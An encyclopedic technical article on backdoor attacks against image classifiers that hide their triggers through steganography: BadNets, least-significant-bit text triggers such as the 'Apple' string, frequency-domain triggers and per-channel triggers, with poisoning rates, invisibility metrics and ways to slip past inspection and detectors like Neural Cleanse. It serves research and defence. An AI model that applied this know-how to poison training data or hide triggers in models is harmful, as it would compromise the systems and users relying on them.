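# Steganographic and text-keyed backdoor triggers in images

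## What a backdoor trigger is and what it means to hide one

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a change the attacker has chosen. Without the trigger, the model works as its owner expects. In an image, the trigger can be as obvious as a sticker on a road sign or as faint as a shift of one brightness level in scattered pixels. Steganographic triggers are faint, and attackers make them with techniques from steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something innocuous. The message may be a string of bits, a logo, a word or a whole instruction. In a text-keyed trigger, the hidden content depends on words the attacker picks.

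### BadNets

The standard example of a backdoor has a visible trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started from an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Training such a network means adjusting its numerical weights until its answers match the labels on a large set of example pictures. Theirs classified handwritten digits with 99.5 per cent accuracy. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image in the collection. They copied a random share of the training images, added the pixel to each copy, gave the copies a false label and mixed them in with the rest. They then trained the network much as usual, though in some cases they had to adjust settings such as the step size before training converged.

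Across all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one, the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave a label other than the attacker's to at most 0.09 per cent of the digits that carried the pixel. A user who checks the network on held-out images would not notice the backdoor, because none of those images contains the trigger.

The user normally fixes the network's architecture, so the attacker uses poisoned training to build a trigger detector into the weights of the same network that reads the digit. When Gu and colleagues inspected the first layer of their backdoored digit networks, they found filters that appeared to do nothing except recognise the trigger. An attacker who could change the architecture could get the same behaviour by running two networks side by side, one to read the digit and one to look for the trigger, and merging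 their outputs.

They repeated the experiment on 8,612 images of American traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. With each trigger, the network classified more than 90 per cent of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs ranged from 87.1 to 90.2 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for a network trained without the backdoor. But with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent. When they put a real sticky note on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

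The weakness of this attack is that people can see the trigger. The attacker has to put it in the training images and again in the image that sets off the backdoor, so a human inspector has two chances to spot the yellow square. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

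### Hidden messages and hidden triggers

The model scenario for steganography is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads everything they send each other. Encryption does not help, because a visibly encrypted letter would get them put in solitary confinement, so they need to hide the plan in a letter that looks ordinary. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) sets out the field's agreed vocabulary. For pictures, the cover image is the original, the message is what the sender hides in it, and the stego image is the result. A secret key usually controls the embedding, for instance by selecting which pixels carry the message. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) divides such a system into three procedures, which generate the shared key, embed the message and extract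 it.

The prisoners must assume that the warden knows the method and lacks only the key. Anderson and Petitcolas therefore offer a working definition in which a scheme is secure if the warden cannot tell stego objects from plain covers without the key. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) uses a stricter definition for messages hidden in machine-written text. The warden may query a source that returns either stego texts or ordinary ones, and must still be unable to tell which kind it returns. The scheme must also be correct, meaning that the intended reader recovers the message.

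A trigger that fully met this definition would be useless to an attacker who can only poison data. The poisoned training set contains stego images under one label and clean images under their true labels, and the backdoor forms only if the network learns to tell the two apart. Like the warden in the prison story, and unlike the recipient, the network must do this without the key. If no efficient procedure can separate stego images from covers without the key, training cannot do it either. An attacker who builds the finished model could in principle put the key inside it.

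The attacker wants people, and any software that screens the images, to find nothing, while the model easily learns to detect the trigger in pictures of every kind from a limited number of examples. A classical steganographer would count that detectability as a defect. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) use least-significant-bit (LSB) embedding, which writes the message into the last binary digit of each pixel value. They chose it because the eye misses the change, but the change disturbs the natural distribution of the bits, which neural networks are good at detecting. They also point out that a trigger that blends into the picture lacks the sharp contrast with surrounding pixels that helps a network learn a visible patch.

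Relying on such traces is risky because a defender can look for them too. Detecting hidden messages is its own discipline, called steganalysis, and Anderson and Petitcolas already regarded plain LSB embedding as trivial for an alert third party to detect and remove. Their paper also discusses copyright marks, which are probably closer to hidden triggers than the prisoner's letter is. Everyone may know that a film carries such a mark, and statistical tests may reveal it, but the owner loses only when someone renders it useless. A trigger can fail in the same way, because a defender can remove it from an image without first finding it.

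Hiding the trigger does not hide the wrong label. In a poisoned dataset of the BadNets type, a stop sign with an invisible trigger is still labeled "speed limit", and anyone who compares the images with their labels can notice the mismatch. *Backdoor Learning*, a 2020 survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues, describes the clean-label attack, in which the attacker avoids this mismatch by altering only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues note that such attacks typically need more poisoned examples to work.

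Papers on backdoors use the word "steganography" in two senses. In the strict sense, the stego image carries a message that a decoder can recover, as in the prisoners' problem. The model under attack need not be that decoder. It may respond to the traces of embedding regardless of what the message says, so a readable word in the image does not show that the model reads it. In the loose sense, any trigger too faint to see counts as steganographic. The invisible triggers that Li, Jiang and colleagues list include a picture blended weakly into the image, low-amplitude noise, an artificial reflection and a slight warping of the whole frame, and none of these needs to carry an extractable message. The sections below state which sense applies to each attack.

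A trigger can also be fixed (the same in every image) or sample-specific (a different pixel pattern in each). This distinction matters a good deal for defence, but it is separate from the previous one. A strict steganographic method can produce either kind of trigger.

### What the attacker controls

Li, Jiang and colleagues sort attackers by their access to the model's development. The most limited attacker only supplies training data, in the form of a poisoned image collection that a user downloads and trains on. This attacker doesn't control the architecture or the training settings, and the user can inspect and filter the images before training, so invisibility matters most here. The model also has to learn the trigger under the user's settings, which can be difficult. Gu and colleagues sometimes had to change the settings even for a bright patch.

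An attacker who controls training has an easier task. For example, a user might send data and a network design to a malicious outside company. The company can poison the data and tune the training process however it likes, as long as it returns a network of that design. The user never sees the poisoned images, so the trigger mainly needs to escape notice when someone uses it. The user can still alter the returned model, such as by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on clean images).

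The most powerful attacker publishes a finished model and so controls everything up to its release. The user controls how images are processed before they reach the model and, if the weights can be downloaded, can change those too. An attack that needs only poisoned data works from all three attacker positions, but someone who only supplies images cannot use an attack that requires control of training.

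An attacker could realistically spread a backdoor by publishing a model. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reports a survey of practitioners in which 48.1 per cent fine-tuned third-party models and only 24.3 per cent said they used none. The journal version of the BadNets paper, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, reported security holes in two popular model repositories that would have let an attacker swap in a backdoored model during the download.

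Fine-tuning does not reliably remove the backdoor either. In the 2017 experiments, Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored American sign classifier on clean Swedish signs. The retrained model scored 74.9 per cent on clean Swedish signs and 61.6 per cent on triggered ones. When they first multiplied the input weights of the trigger-detecting neurons by 20, it scored 68.3 per cent on clean signs and 45.1 per cent on triggered ones. The backdoor's effect survived only as a loss of accuracy, which was fairly modest without the stronger weights.

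Studies of defences usually assume that the user also has a trusted set of clean images that were not used in training. *SoK* (2025), an evaluation of backdoor defences, makes this assumption in all its threat models.

### How papers measure success and invisibility

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Writing *f* for the model, *x* for a test image with true label *y*, and *T*(*x*) for the same image with the trigger, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define them as

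$$\text{attack success rate}=\Pr\big[f(T(x))=y_{\text{target}}\big],\qquad \text{clean accuracy}=\Pr\big[f(x)=y\big].$$

Some papers call clean accuracy "benign accuracy" or "functionality". If the test images include members of the target class, even a model without a backdoor has an attack success rate above zero, about 10 per cent with ten classes of equal size. Li, Xue and colleagues avoid this by adding the trigger only to test images from other classes.

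The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's label or output. A low rate helps the attacker hide, and it is all that is possible when the attacker can slip only a few images into a large collection. Papers calculate the rate differently. Ten triggered copies added to every hundred originals equal 10 per cent of the originals but 9.1 per cent of the final set. A clean-label paper may count only within the target class, so if there are ten equal classes, a reported rate of 50 per cent is 5 per cent of the whole set.

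For invisibility the commonest measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. With *n* pixel values running from 0 to 255, *x* the cover image and *x′* the stego image,

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x'_i-x_i)^2,\qquad \text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}.$$

MSE is the mean squared error, and a higher PSNR means a closer match. Suppose an attacker replaces the last bit of every pixel value with a random message bit. Half the time the new bit differs from the old one and the value moves by one level, for a squared error of 1. The MSE is therefore 0.5, and the PSNR is 10 log₁₀(65,025 / 0.5), or about 51 dB. Replacing the second-lowest bit instead moves values by two levels, which raises the MSE to 2 and lowers the PSNR to about 45 dB.

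PSNR averages over the picture, so papers often add the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i |x'_i-x_i|.$$

The L-infinity norm is 1 for last-bit replacement. The BadNets single-pixel trigger, which turns one pixel of a 28-by-28 digit from black to full white, has an L-infinity norm of 255, the maximum possible, and a PSNR of about 29 dB, although it leaves 783 of the 784 pixels unchanged.

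Neither number follows human vision closely. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring a photograph changes its look a great deal but its pixel values little. Their alternative, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), passes both images through a network trained for another task, such as classification, and compares the network's internal responses at several layers, using weights fitted to human judgments. A lower LPIPS means a closer match between the images. In the main test, people saw a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, and picked the version closer to the original. Across the full dataset of 484,000 judgments, the deep-network distances matched people's choices far better than PSNR did.

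All of these distances compare a stego image with its cover. The attacker has both, but someone screening a downloaded dataset usually has only the stego image. Software can find statistical traces in that image's lowest bits that no measure of human vision would detect.

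## Writing a word into the lowest bits of the pixels

The simplest way to put words into a trigger is to store text in the lowest bits of an image's colour values. Li, Xue and colleagues built a backdoor this way in a 2019 paper, published in a journal in 2021. Like BadNets, their attack uses poisoned copies with false labels, but it replaces the bright patch with a hidden string. The paper also describes a second attack, whose trigger is faint optimised noise with no hidden message.

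### From letters to colour values

An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, written in eight binary digits. For example, 138 is 10001010. The last digit counts for one, so writing a 1 there gives 10001011, or 139, and writing a 0 leaves 138 unchanged. Li and colleagues misprint 138 as 10000110, which is 134.

The text has to become bits as well. Li and colleagues use ASCII, a standard code that gives every character a number, and write each number in eight bits. Their trigger is built from the word "Apple":

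| Letter | ASCII number | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 01000001 |
| p | 112 | 01110000 |
| p | 112 | 01110000 |
| l | 108 | 01101100 |
| e | 101 | 01100101 |

The procedure goes through the image's colour values in order and overwrites the last binary digit of each with the next bit of the text. Suppose the first eight values are 138, 91, 200, 17, 64, 65, 230 and 54. The letter A is encoded as the bits 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. In binary, even numbers end in 0 and odd numbers in 1, so only three values change: 17 becomes 16, 65 becomes 64 and 54 becomes 55.

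A program given the order in which the bits were written can read them back, eight at a time, and recover the string exactly. The method is therefore steganography in the strict sense, but it uses no secret key, so anyone who thinks to look in the lowest bits can read the message.

If a text is too long to fit in the lowest bit of every value in the image, the procedure returns to the start of the image and continues in the second-lowest bit. The bits in one position across the whole image form a bit plane. Changing a bit moves a value by one level in the lowest plane, two in the next, then four, then eight. Li and colleagues use at most four planes, which limits the change in any value to 15 levels, because they expect larger changes to be conspicuous.

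### How much text an image holds

An image of width *W* and height *H* with *C* colour channels has *W* × *H* × *C* values, so *k* planes hold

$$\frac{W\times H\times C\times k}{8}\ \text{characters.}$$

One of the paper's test collections is CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels and has three colour channels, so each bit plane holds 3,072 bits. Four planes hold 12,288 bits, or 1,536 eight-bit characters.

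The trigger in the main experiments is "Apple" repeated 100 times. Its 500 characters take up 4,000 bits, which fill the lowest bit plane of a CIFAR-10 image and 928 bits of the second. No color value changes by more than three levels. If the original low bits are 0 as often as 1, the PSNR is about 47 dB.

The same string does not fit the paper's other main test collection so easily. MNIST consists of handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels with a single channel, so one plane holds only 784 bits. Five planes hold 3,920 bits, and the last 80 bits of the string would have to go into a sixth, beyond the paper's own limit of four. Li and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this. They may have enlarged the digits or copied the grey values into three channels, as people often do to feed MNIST to a network designed for photographs. Either change would make room:

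| Image format | Bits per plane | Planes needed for 4,000 bits | Characters in four planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, colour (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 2 | 1,536 |
| 28 × 28, grey (MNIST) | 784 | 6 | 392 |
| 32 × 32, grey | 1,024 | 4 | 512 |
| 28 × 28, copied into three channels | 2,352 | 2 | 1,176 |

### Why a network can learn the string

The same bits are written into every image, but which pixels change depends on the image. Where the string has a 1, a pixel value of 138 becomes 139, while a value of 139 stays the same. The difference between the stego image and its cover therefore varies from image to image, even though the bits that the network learns to detect as the trigger are fixed.

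A little arithmetic shows what the poisoned images have in common. Write *b* for the original lowest bit at some position and *w* for the bit that the string writes there. The value changes by *w* − *b*. Over many pictures *b* is 0 about half the time, so the average change is

$$\mathbb{E}[w-b]=w-\tfrac12 .$$

On average, positions end up half a level brighter where the string has a 1 and half a level darker where it has a 0. The poisoned images therefore share a very faint fixed pattern. The rest of their content varies, so its effects tend to cancel out when training adds them up.

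An ideal detector for this pattern would add up all the values where the string has a 1 and subtract all those where it has a 0. Over *n* written bits in the lowest plane, the pattern contributes about *n*/2 to the total. The pictures' own fine detail contributes a random amount that grows only with the square root of *n*. If σ is the typical size of that detail at one position, and positions vary independently, the pattern stands out from it by a factor of

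$$\frac{n/2}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}=\frac{\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}.$$

A string four times as long is twice as easy to pick out. A bit written in the second-lowest plane helps more than one in the lowest, since it changes the pixel's value by a whole level on average.

This fits what Li and colleagues found when they varied the length of the text on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 5 per cent. The network needed 300 epochs (passes through the training set) to converge with 200 characters of text, and 11 with 600. As the text got longer, the attack success rate rose steadily and the stego image became less similar to the cover.

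A 200-character string fills about half of the lowest bit plane. A 600-character string fills the whole plane and puts another 1,728 bits into the second-lowest. By the estimate above, the longer string stands out nearly three times as clearly, partly because it changes more values and partly because it changes some of them by a larger amount. The experiment does not separate these two effects. It also used only one word, so it measures the effect of length but does not show which words are easier to learn.

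Repetition may also help. "Apple" takes 40 bits, so when it is written repeatedly into an image 32 pixels wide, the pattern of bits recurs every five rows, whether the procedure writes the three channels together or one after another. Image classifiers are usually convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole picture, so each filter can respond to a recurring pattern in several places.

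Research on steganalysis offers separate evidence that a fixed pattern is much easier to learn than hidden data in general. In *Deep learning is a good steganalysis tool when embedding key is reused*, Pibre, Pasquet and colleagues (2015) trained a convolutional network to tell covers from stego images made with S-UNIWARD, a more careful method than LSB replacement. The network was wrong 7.4 per cent of the time when every image used the same key, but 45.31 per cent of the time when the key changed from image to image, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A larger network reduced the error with changing keys only to 38.10 per cent.

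When the key was reused, some pixels almost always changed and others never did, and Pibre and colleagues think the network learned which were which. It still worked on pictures from six cameras that were not used in training, with an error rate of 5.16 per cent. A backdoor also has to work on new images. The "Apple" string is even more regular than a reused key, because it fixes the contents of the bits as well as their positions.

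Their experiments also suggest why a short string takes so long to learn. Their network first passed each image through a filter that suppresses the picture and keeps the fine noise, and networks without this filter converged much more slowly. They also got better results when they removed pooling, which blurs the faint signal by averaging or otherwise merging neighbouring values. An ordinary image classifier has no such filter, and it usually shrinks its internal maps from layer to layer.

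A trigger that carries no text can also benefit from being spread over many pixels. *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* (2022) describes a trigger made of random binary noise that covers the whole picture and changes each pixel only slightly. The trigger achieved an attack success rate of almost 100 per cent. According to a mathematical analysis in the paper, such a trigger becomes more effective as image resolution rises. This agrees with the square-root rule, since a larger picture has more positions.

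### How the attack performed

Li and colleagues start with a network already trained on clean data. They write the string into images from one source class, relabel those images as the target class, and mix them with the clean training set. They then continue training, and for MNIST they specify small batches and small steps. The poisoned network should misclassify only triggered images from the source class, so each ordered pair of source and target needs its own backdoor. They tried all 90 pairs on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each.

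For one MNIST pair, the digits 4 and 7, they compared the hidden string with two BadNets triggers:

| Trigger | Poisoning rate within the source class | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bright pixel | 50% | 80 | 99.11% | 99.49% |
| Pattern of four bright pixels | 10% | 5 | 99.22% | 99.19% |
| "Apple" × 100 | 10% | 20 | 99.01% | 98.17% |

The network was 99.5 per cent accurate before the attack. The string was harder to learn than four bright pixels but easier to learn than a single pixel, which needed five times as many poisoned images and four times as many epochs. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so poisoning 10 per cent of one digit's images means poisoning about 600, or 1 per cent of the whole training set.

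Other pairs did worse, and the attack made the network classify a 2 as a 6 on only 68.22 per cent of triggered images. Accuracy on clean images fell from 99.5 to 96.19 per cent in the worst case, a loss that an owner who tests the model might well notice. The original BadNets experiments on handwritten digits had no such weaknesses. Li and colleagues suggest that some classes lie further apart inside the network, which makes it harder to build a shortcut between them. They also suggest that a longer string would help, but they give no result with one for the 2-to-6 pair.

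The reported attack success on CIFAR-10 was high for all 90 pairs. Poisoning 4 per cent of the source class was enough for a success rate of 96.6 per cent. Each class has 5,000 training images, so the attacker needed to poison about 200, or 0.4 per cent of the full training set.

The attack needed a much higher poisoning rate on GTSRB, a collection of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. It had to poison 22 per cent of the images in the class to succeed 95.11 per cent of the time. That would be about 436 images in a class of 1,980, the size of one that Li and colleagues used in another test.

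They also checked whether the false labels alone could account for the result. For three pairs of traffic signs, they trained one network on relabelled images that contained the string and another on relabelled images without it. The table gives each network's clean accuracy and then its attack success rate:

| Source → target | With the string | Labels changed, no string |
|---|---|---|
| Stop → speed limit | 96.78% / 92.59% | 97.32% / 0.00% |
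| Warning → stop | 97.26% / 98.89% | 97.53% / 2.05% |
| Speed limit → warning | 96.83% / 96.41% | 97.02% / 0.00% |

The false labels therefore did almost nothing by themselves, and the network had learned to respond to the embedding. But this does not show that it responded to "Apple" in particular. Showing that would require testing the trained network on images that carry a different string of the same length, or random bits, to see whether they also trigger the backdoor. Li and colleagues report no such test.

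The paper's best evidence on this point comes from an experiment designed to defeat Neural Cleanse, a method for detecting backdoors. The experiment used a single network with a different hidden trigger for each of the 43 traffic-sign classes. The average attack success rate was 90.96 per cent, with a clean accuracy of 92.35 per cent. Detecting only that the lowest bits had been changed would not have been enough to choose among 43 labels, so the network must have distinguished the triggers somehow. However, the paper does not list the strings, which may have differed in length as well as in content, and a network can distinguish bit patterns perfectly without representing letters or words.

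In all these experiments, the attacker controls the training. Li and colleagues present their attacker as a malicious company that trains models for clients. They don't report testing the case where a user downloads the poisoned images and trains a new network from scratch. Such a user would often shift and flip the images at random during training, which would move the string's bits to different positions.

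The attacker also has to deliver the trigger as a digital file, because a one-level change in brightness can't be reliably reproduced on a physical object such as a stop sign. The file must reach the model with its pixel values intact, but invisible triggers may not survive compression, according to *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026).

### Measuring how visible the string is

Besides LPIPS, the paper measures visibility with the perceptual adversarial similarity score, or PASS, from Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*. They wanted a score that would tolerate a small shift or rotation, which changes many pixel values but leaves a picture looking natural. PASS therefore has two steps. The procedure first lines up the altered image with the original as well as it can, by moving, turning or tilting it. It then computes the structural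 similarity index (SSIM), which compares the two images window by window. For windows *x* and *y*, with the constants that Li and colleagues use, the formula can be written as

$$\text{SSIM}=\left(1-\frac{(m_x-m_y)^2}{C_1+m_x^2+m_y^2}\right)\left(1-\frac{v_{x-y}}{C_2+v_x+v_y}\right).$$

Here *m* is the average brightness of a window, *v* its variance, and *v* with the subscript *x* − *y* the variance of the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two windows. The constants C₁ ≈ 6.5 and C₂ ≈ 58.5 prevent division by zero. The left-hand factor compares brightness, and the right-hand factor compares contrast and structure together. PASS is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. LSB embedding does not move any pixels, so the alignment step has nothing to correct and PASS is the same as plain SSIM.

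| Average PASS | One bright pixel | Pattern of four bright pixels | "Apple" × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.9890 | 0.9610 | 0.9994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9916 | 0.9714 | 0.9997 |
| GTSRB | 0.9909 | 0.9695 | 0.9997 |

The string scores best on every dataset, and LPIPS gives the same ranking. On CIFAR-10, the LPIPS distance is 0.00014 for the string and 0.0238 for the four-pixel pattern.

A high PASS score does not mean that a trigger is invisible, though. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) treats 0.95 as the cutoff for an altered image that people would accept as the original. Every trigger in the table meets that cutoff, including four bright pixels that anyone can see, because PASS, like PSNR, is an average and most of the picture has not changed. Greyscale conversion can also hide changes. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) computed PASS on greyscale versions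 of its images, where a change of colour that keeps the same brightness would barely affect the score.

The MNIST score is also a clue to how the string fitted into the images. The background of an MNIST digit is black, with a value of 0. If the string filled the lowest five bit planes of a 28 by 28 grey image, the background pixels would take values up to 31 and average about 12. The brightness factor in a black window would then fall to 1 − 12² / (6.5 + 12²), or about 0.04. Li and colleagues can hardly have obtained 0.9994 from such images, so they must have used a layout that changes the pixels less than the one their description implies for a plain MNIST digit.

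### Later triggers in the low bits

Two later attacks hide pictures or textures instead of text, and both change pixel values by more than the "Apple" string does. Ahmadi, Chen and Lin (2024), in *Securing AI Models Against Backdoor Attacks*, wrote a picture of a stop sign into the three lowest bits of traffic-sign images, aiming to make a network classify them as stop signs. This could change each value by up to seven levels. Their smaller images were 100 by 100 pixels in colour, so the three lowest bit planes hold 90,000 bits, more than twenty times the length of the "Apple" string.

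Even so, the attack worked less well on a small network with four convolutional layers. Its success rate ranged from 60.93 to 92.63 per cent depending on the trigger settings, while clean accuracy fell from 96.96 per cent to between 93.84 and 96.53. The highest success rate on deeper networks was 98.03 per cent. Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that shallow models have trouble learning the hidden information, so the attack's success depends on the victim's choice of network as well as on the number of bits.

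*LBP-LSB Co-Optimisation for Dynamic Unseen Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses a description of texture in place of the stop sign. For each pixel of a small trigger picture, the method checks which of the eight neighbours are at least as bright and records the results as eight bits. It keeps four of these and writes them over the four lowest bits of a pixel in the cover image, using the same four in all three channels. On CIFAR-10 the trigger picture is 16 by 16 pixels, so the message has only 1,024 bits, about a quarter as many as the "Apple" string. But a pixel's value in each channel can change by up to 15 levels, and the reported PSNR is only a little above 36 dB.

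At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, this attack succeeded on 99.43 per cent of triggered CIFAR-10 images, with a clean accuracy of 93.12 per cent. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images, it succeeded on 98.51 per cent, slightly below the 99.06 per cent for BadNets.

The texture block's position also changes between images. A pseudo-random number generator seeded with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the image's contents picks the position. Every image carries the same message, but the pixels that carry it vary, so the trigger's placement is sample-specific. A convolutional network can handle this more easily than the simple detector described earlier, because its filters scan the whole picture. An ordinary recipient, who has only the stego image, cannot recompute the position because embedding the message changes the image and therefore its hash. The recipient would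 have to search the 289 places where a 16 by 16 block fits.

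## Writing the trigger into frequency coefficients

An attacker can hide a trigger in an image's wave patterns instead of its pixel bits. The attacker expresses the image as a sum of these patterns, changes the strength of one or two, and converts the result back into pixels. The usual tool is the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. It calculates how much of each pattern, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard, a square block of pixels contains. These amounts are the block's frequency coefficients.

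### One changed coefficient

For a block of *N* by *N* pixels, with value *x*(*i*, *j*) in row *i* and column *j* (counting from 0), the coefficient for vertical frequency *u* and horizontal frequency *v* is

$$X(u,v)=a_u a_v\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}x(i,j)\cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{2N}\cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{2N},$$

where *a*₀ = √(1/*N*) and every other *a* is √(2/*N*). The inverse transform rebuilds each pixel by adding up the patterns:

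$$x(i,j)=\sum_{u=0}^{N-1}\sum_{v=0}^{N-1}a_u a_v\,X(u,v)\cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{2N}\cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{2N}.$$

JPEG uses blocks of 8 by 8, but a 4 by 4 block shows the principle. Here is a smooth patch of grey and its coefficients, rounded to one decimal place:

$$\begin{pmatrix}120&122&126&130\\118&121&125&128\\115&118&122&126\\112&116&120&123\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}485.5&-15.9&0.5&-0.5\\10.3&0.6&0.8&0.3\\-1.0&0.0&0.0&0.0\\0.1&-0.3&0.7&-0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

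The top left coefficient is four times the block's average brightness. Frequency increases to the right and downwards, and the coefficients there are close to zero. Photographs in general have most of their energy in the low frequencies, as *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) notes.

Now raise the coefficient in the third row and third column, a middle frequency, from 0 to 8 and invert the transform:

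$$\begin{pmatrix}122&120&124&132\\116&123&127&126\\113&120&124&124\\114&114&118&125\end{pmatrix}$$

Every pixel has moved by exactly two levels, some up and some down. The transform preserves the total squared change (8² = 16 × 2²), so the same coefficient change moves each pixel less, on average, in a larger block. Changing one coefficient by 8 moves a typical pixel by one level in an 8 by 8 block and by a quarter of a level in a 32 by 32 block.

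Coefficients can also carry a message, because a program can recompute them from the stego image. For instance, the sender can round a coefficient to an even multiple of a step size to write a 0 and to an odd multiple to write a 1.

People notice changes to low-frequency coefficients because these describe broad areas of light and shade. High-frequency coefficients are fragile because JPEG divides each coefficient by a step and rounds the result, usually with larger steps for finer patterns. With a step of 10, the 8 in the example comes back as 10 and the trigger mostly survives, but with a step of 20 the 8 comes back as 0. Steganographers therefore often use middle-frequency coefficients.

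### What a network learns most easily

An invisible, durable trigger works only if the network learns it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* with an attack called FTrojan. It separates a picture's brightness from its colour and changes the two colour channels, to which the eye is less sensitive. In every 32 by 32 block, it adds a fixed amount, 30 for small images and 50 for large ones, to one middle-frequency and one high-frequency coefficient.

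At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, the attack succeeded on 99.25 to 99.97 per cent of triggered images across five datasets. The paper's summary gives a lower average, 98.78 per cent, which does not match its table. PSNR was between 37.7 and 40.9 dB on the four colour datasets. Because the DCT is linear, changing the same coefficients by the same amounts adds the same faint pixel pattern to every image. FTrojan's trigger is therefore fixed and carries no message.

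Wang and colleagues also moved the trigger to different frequencies while keeping its size the same. Position (0, 0) is the flat tone and (31, 31) the finest pattern:

| Changed coefficient | Success on GTSRB | Success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 44.71% | 70.85% |
| (8, 8) | 77.11% | 13.72% |
| (12, 12) | 96.65% | 90.36% |
| (20, 20) | 95.21% | 99.71% |
| (28, 28) | 98.73% | 99.94% |

The small block above shows the likely reason. Low-frequency coefficients are large and differ a lot from picture to picture, so a fixed addition is hard to pick out. High-frequency coefficients are near zero in almost every picture, so the same addition stands out. An attacker who expects no compression or smoothing would therefore do best with high frequencies, while middle frequencies are a compromise between standing out and surviving those operations.

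Other attacks use a search to choose which frequencies to modify. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) selects the components the model is most sensitive to. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) uses an evolutionary search to find a trigger among the low frequencies, so triggers are not always placed in the middle frequencies.

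### A trigger in each colour channel

In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (January 2022), Xue, Ni and colleagues used DCT steganography to hide a short text in the red, green or blue channel of an image. The method splits the channel into 8 by 8 blocks, applies the DCT to each and ranks the blocks by their coefficients. It then writes the bits of the text into blocks with small coefficients and inverts the transform.

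In the main experiments, the text is two bytes per channel, enough for two ASCII characters, compared with 500 characters in the "Apple" trigger. A CIFAR-10 channel has 16 blocks, so the 16 bits average one per block. Xue and colleagues do not say what the text was or how a bit changes a coefficient. The method is steganography in the strict sense, but they report no attempt to read the text back.

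The attack has two versions. In the N-to-N version, the attacker assigns each channel a different target label, makes three copies of each chosen training image, hides the trigger in a different channel of each copy, and gives the copy that channel's label. At test time, the attacker chooses the target label by putting the trigger in the corresponding channel. In the N-to-One version, all three copies get the same label, and the backdoor is supposed to fire only when all three channels of a test image carry the trigger.

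Xue and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 and on ten classes chosen at random from Tiny-ImageNet, with a poisoning rate of 10 per cent for N-to-N and 3 per cent for N-to-One. These are the average success rates:

| Version | Channels with the trigger | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-to-N | Red | 93.04% | 93.29% |
| N-to-N | Green | 95.09% | 93.09% |
| N-to-N | Blue | 93.95% | 91.55% |
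| N-to-One | Red only | 25.04% | 24.24% |
| N-to-One | Green only | 24.23% | 22.78% |
| N-to-One | Blue only | 25.33% | 23.93% |
| N-to-One | All three | 90.22% | 89.53% |

Clean accuracy fell by 1.18 to 1.60 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives 93.95 and 91.55 per cent as the N-to-N averages, but those are the blue-channel figures. The averages across all three channels are about 94.0 and 92.6 per cent. Individual runs varied widely, from 83.89 to 100 per cent for the red channel on Tiny-ImageNet.

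The N-to-One result seems odd because no training image had the trigger in all three channels, and every poisoned example paired a trigger in just one channel with the target label. The attack seems to work because, at a low poisoning rate, the network learns this association only weakly, so a single trigger shifts its output part of the way towards the target and three together shift it far enough to change the prediction.

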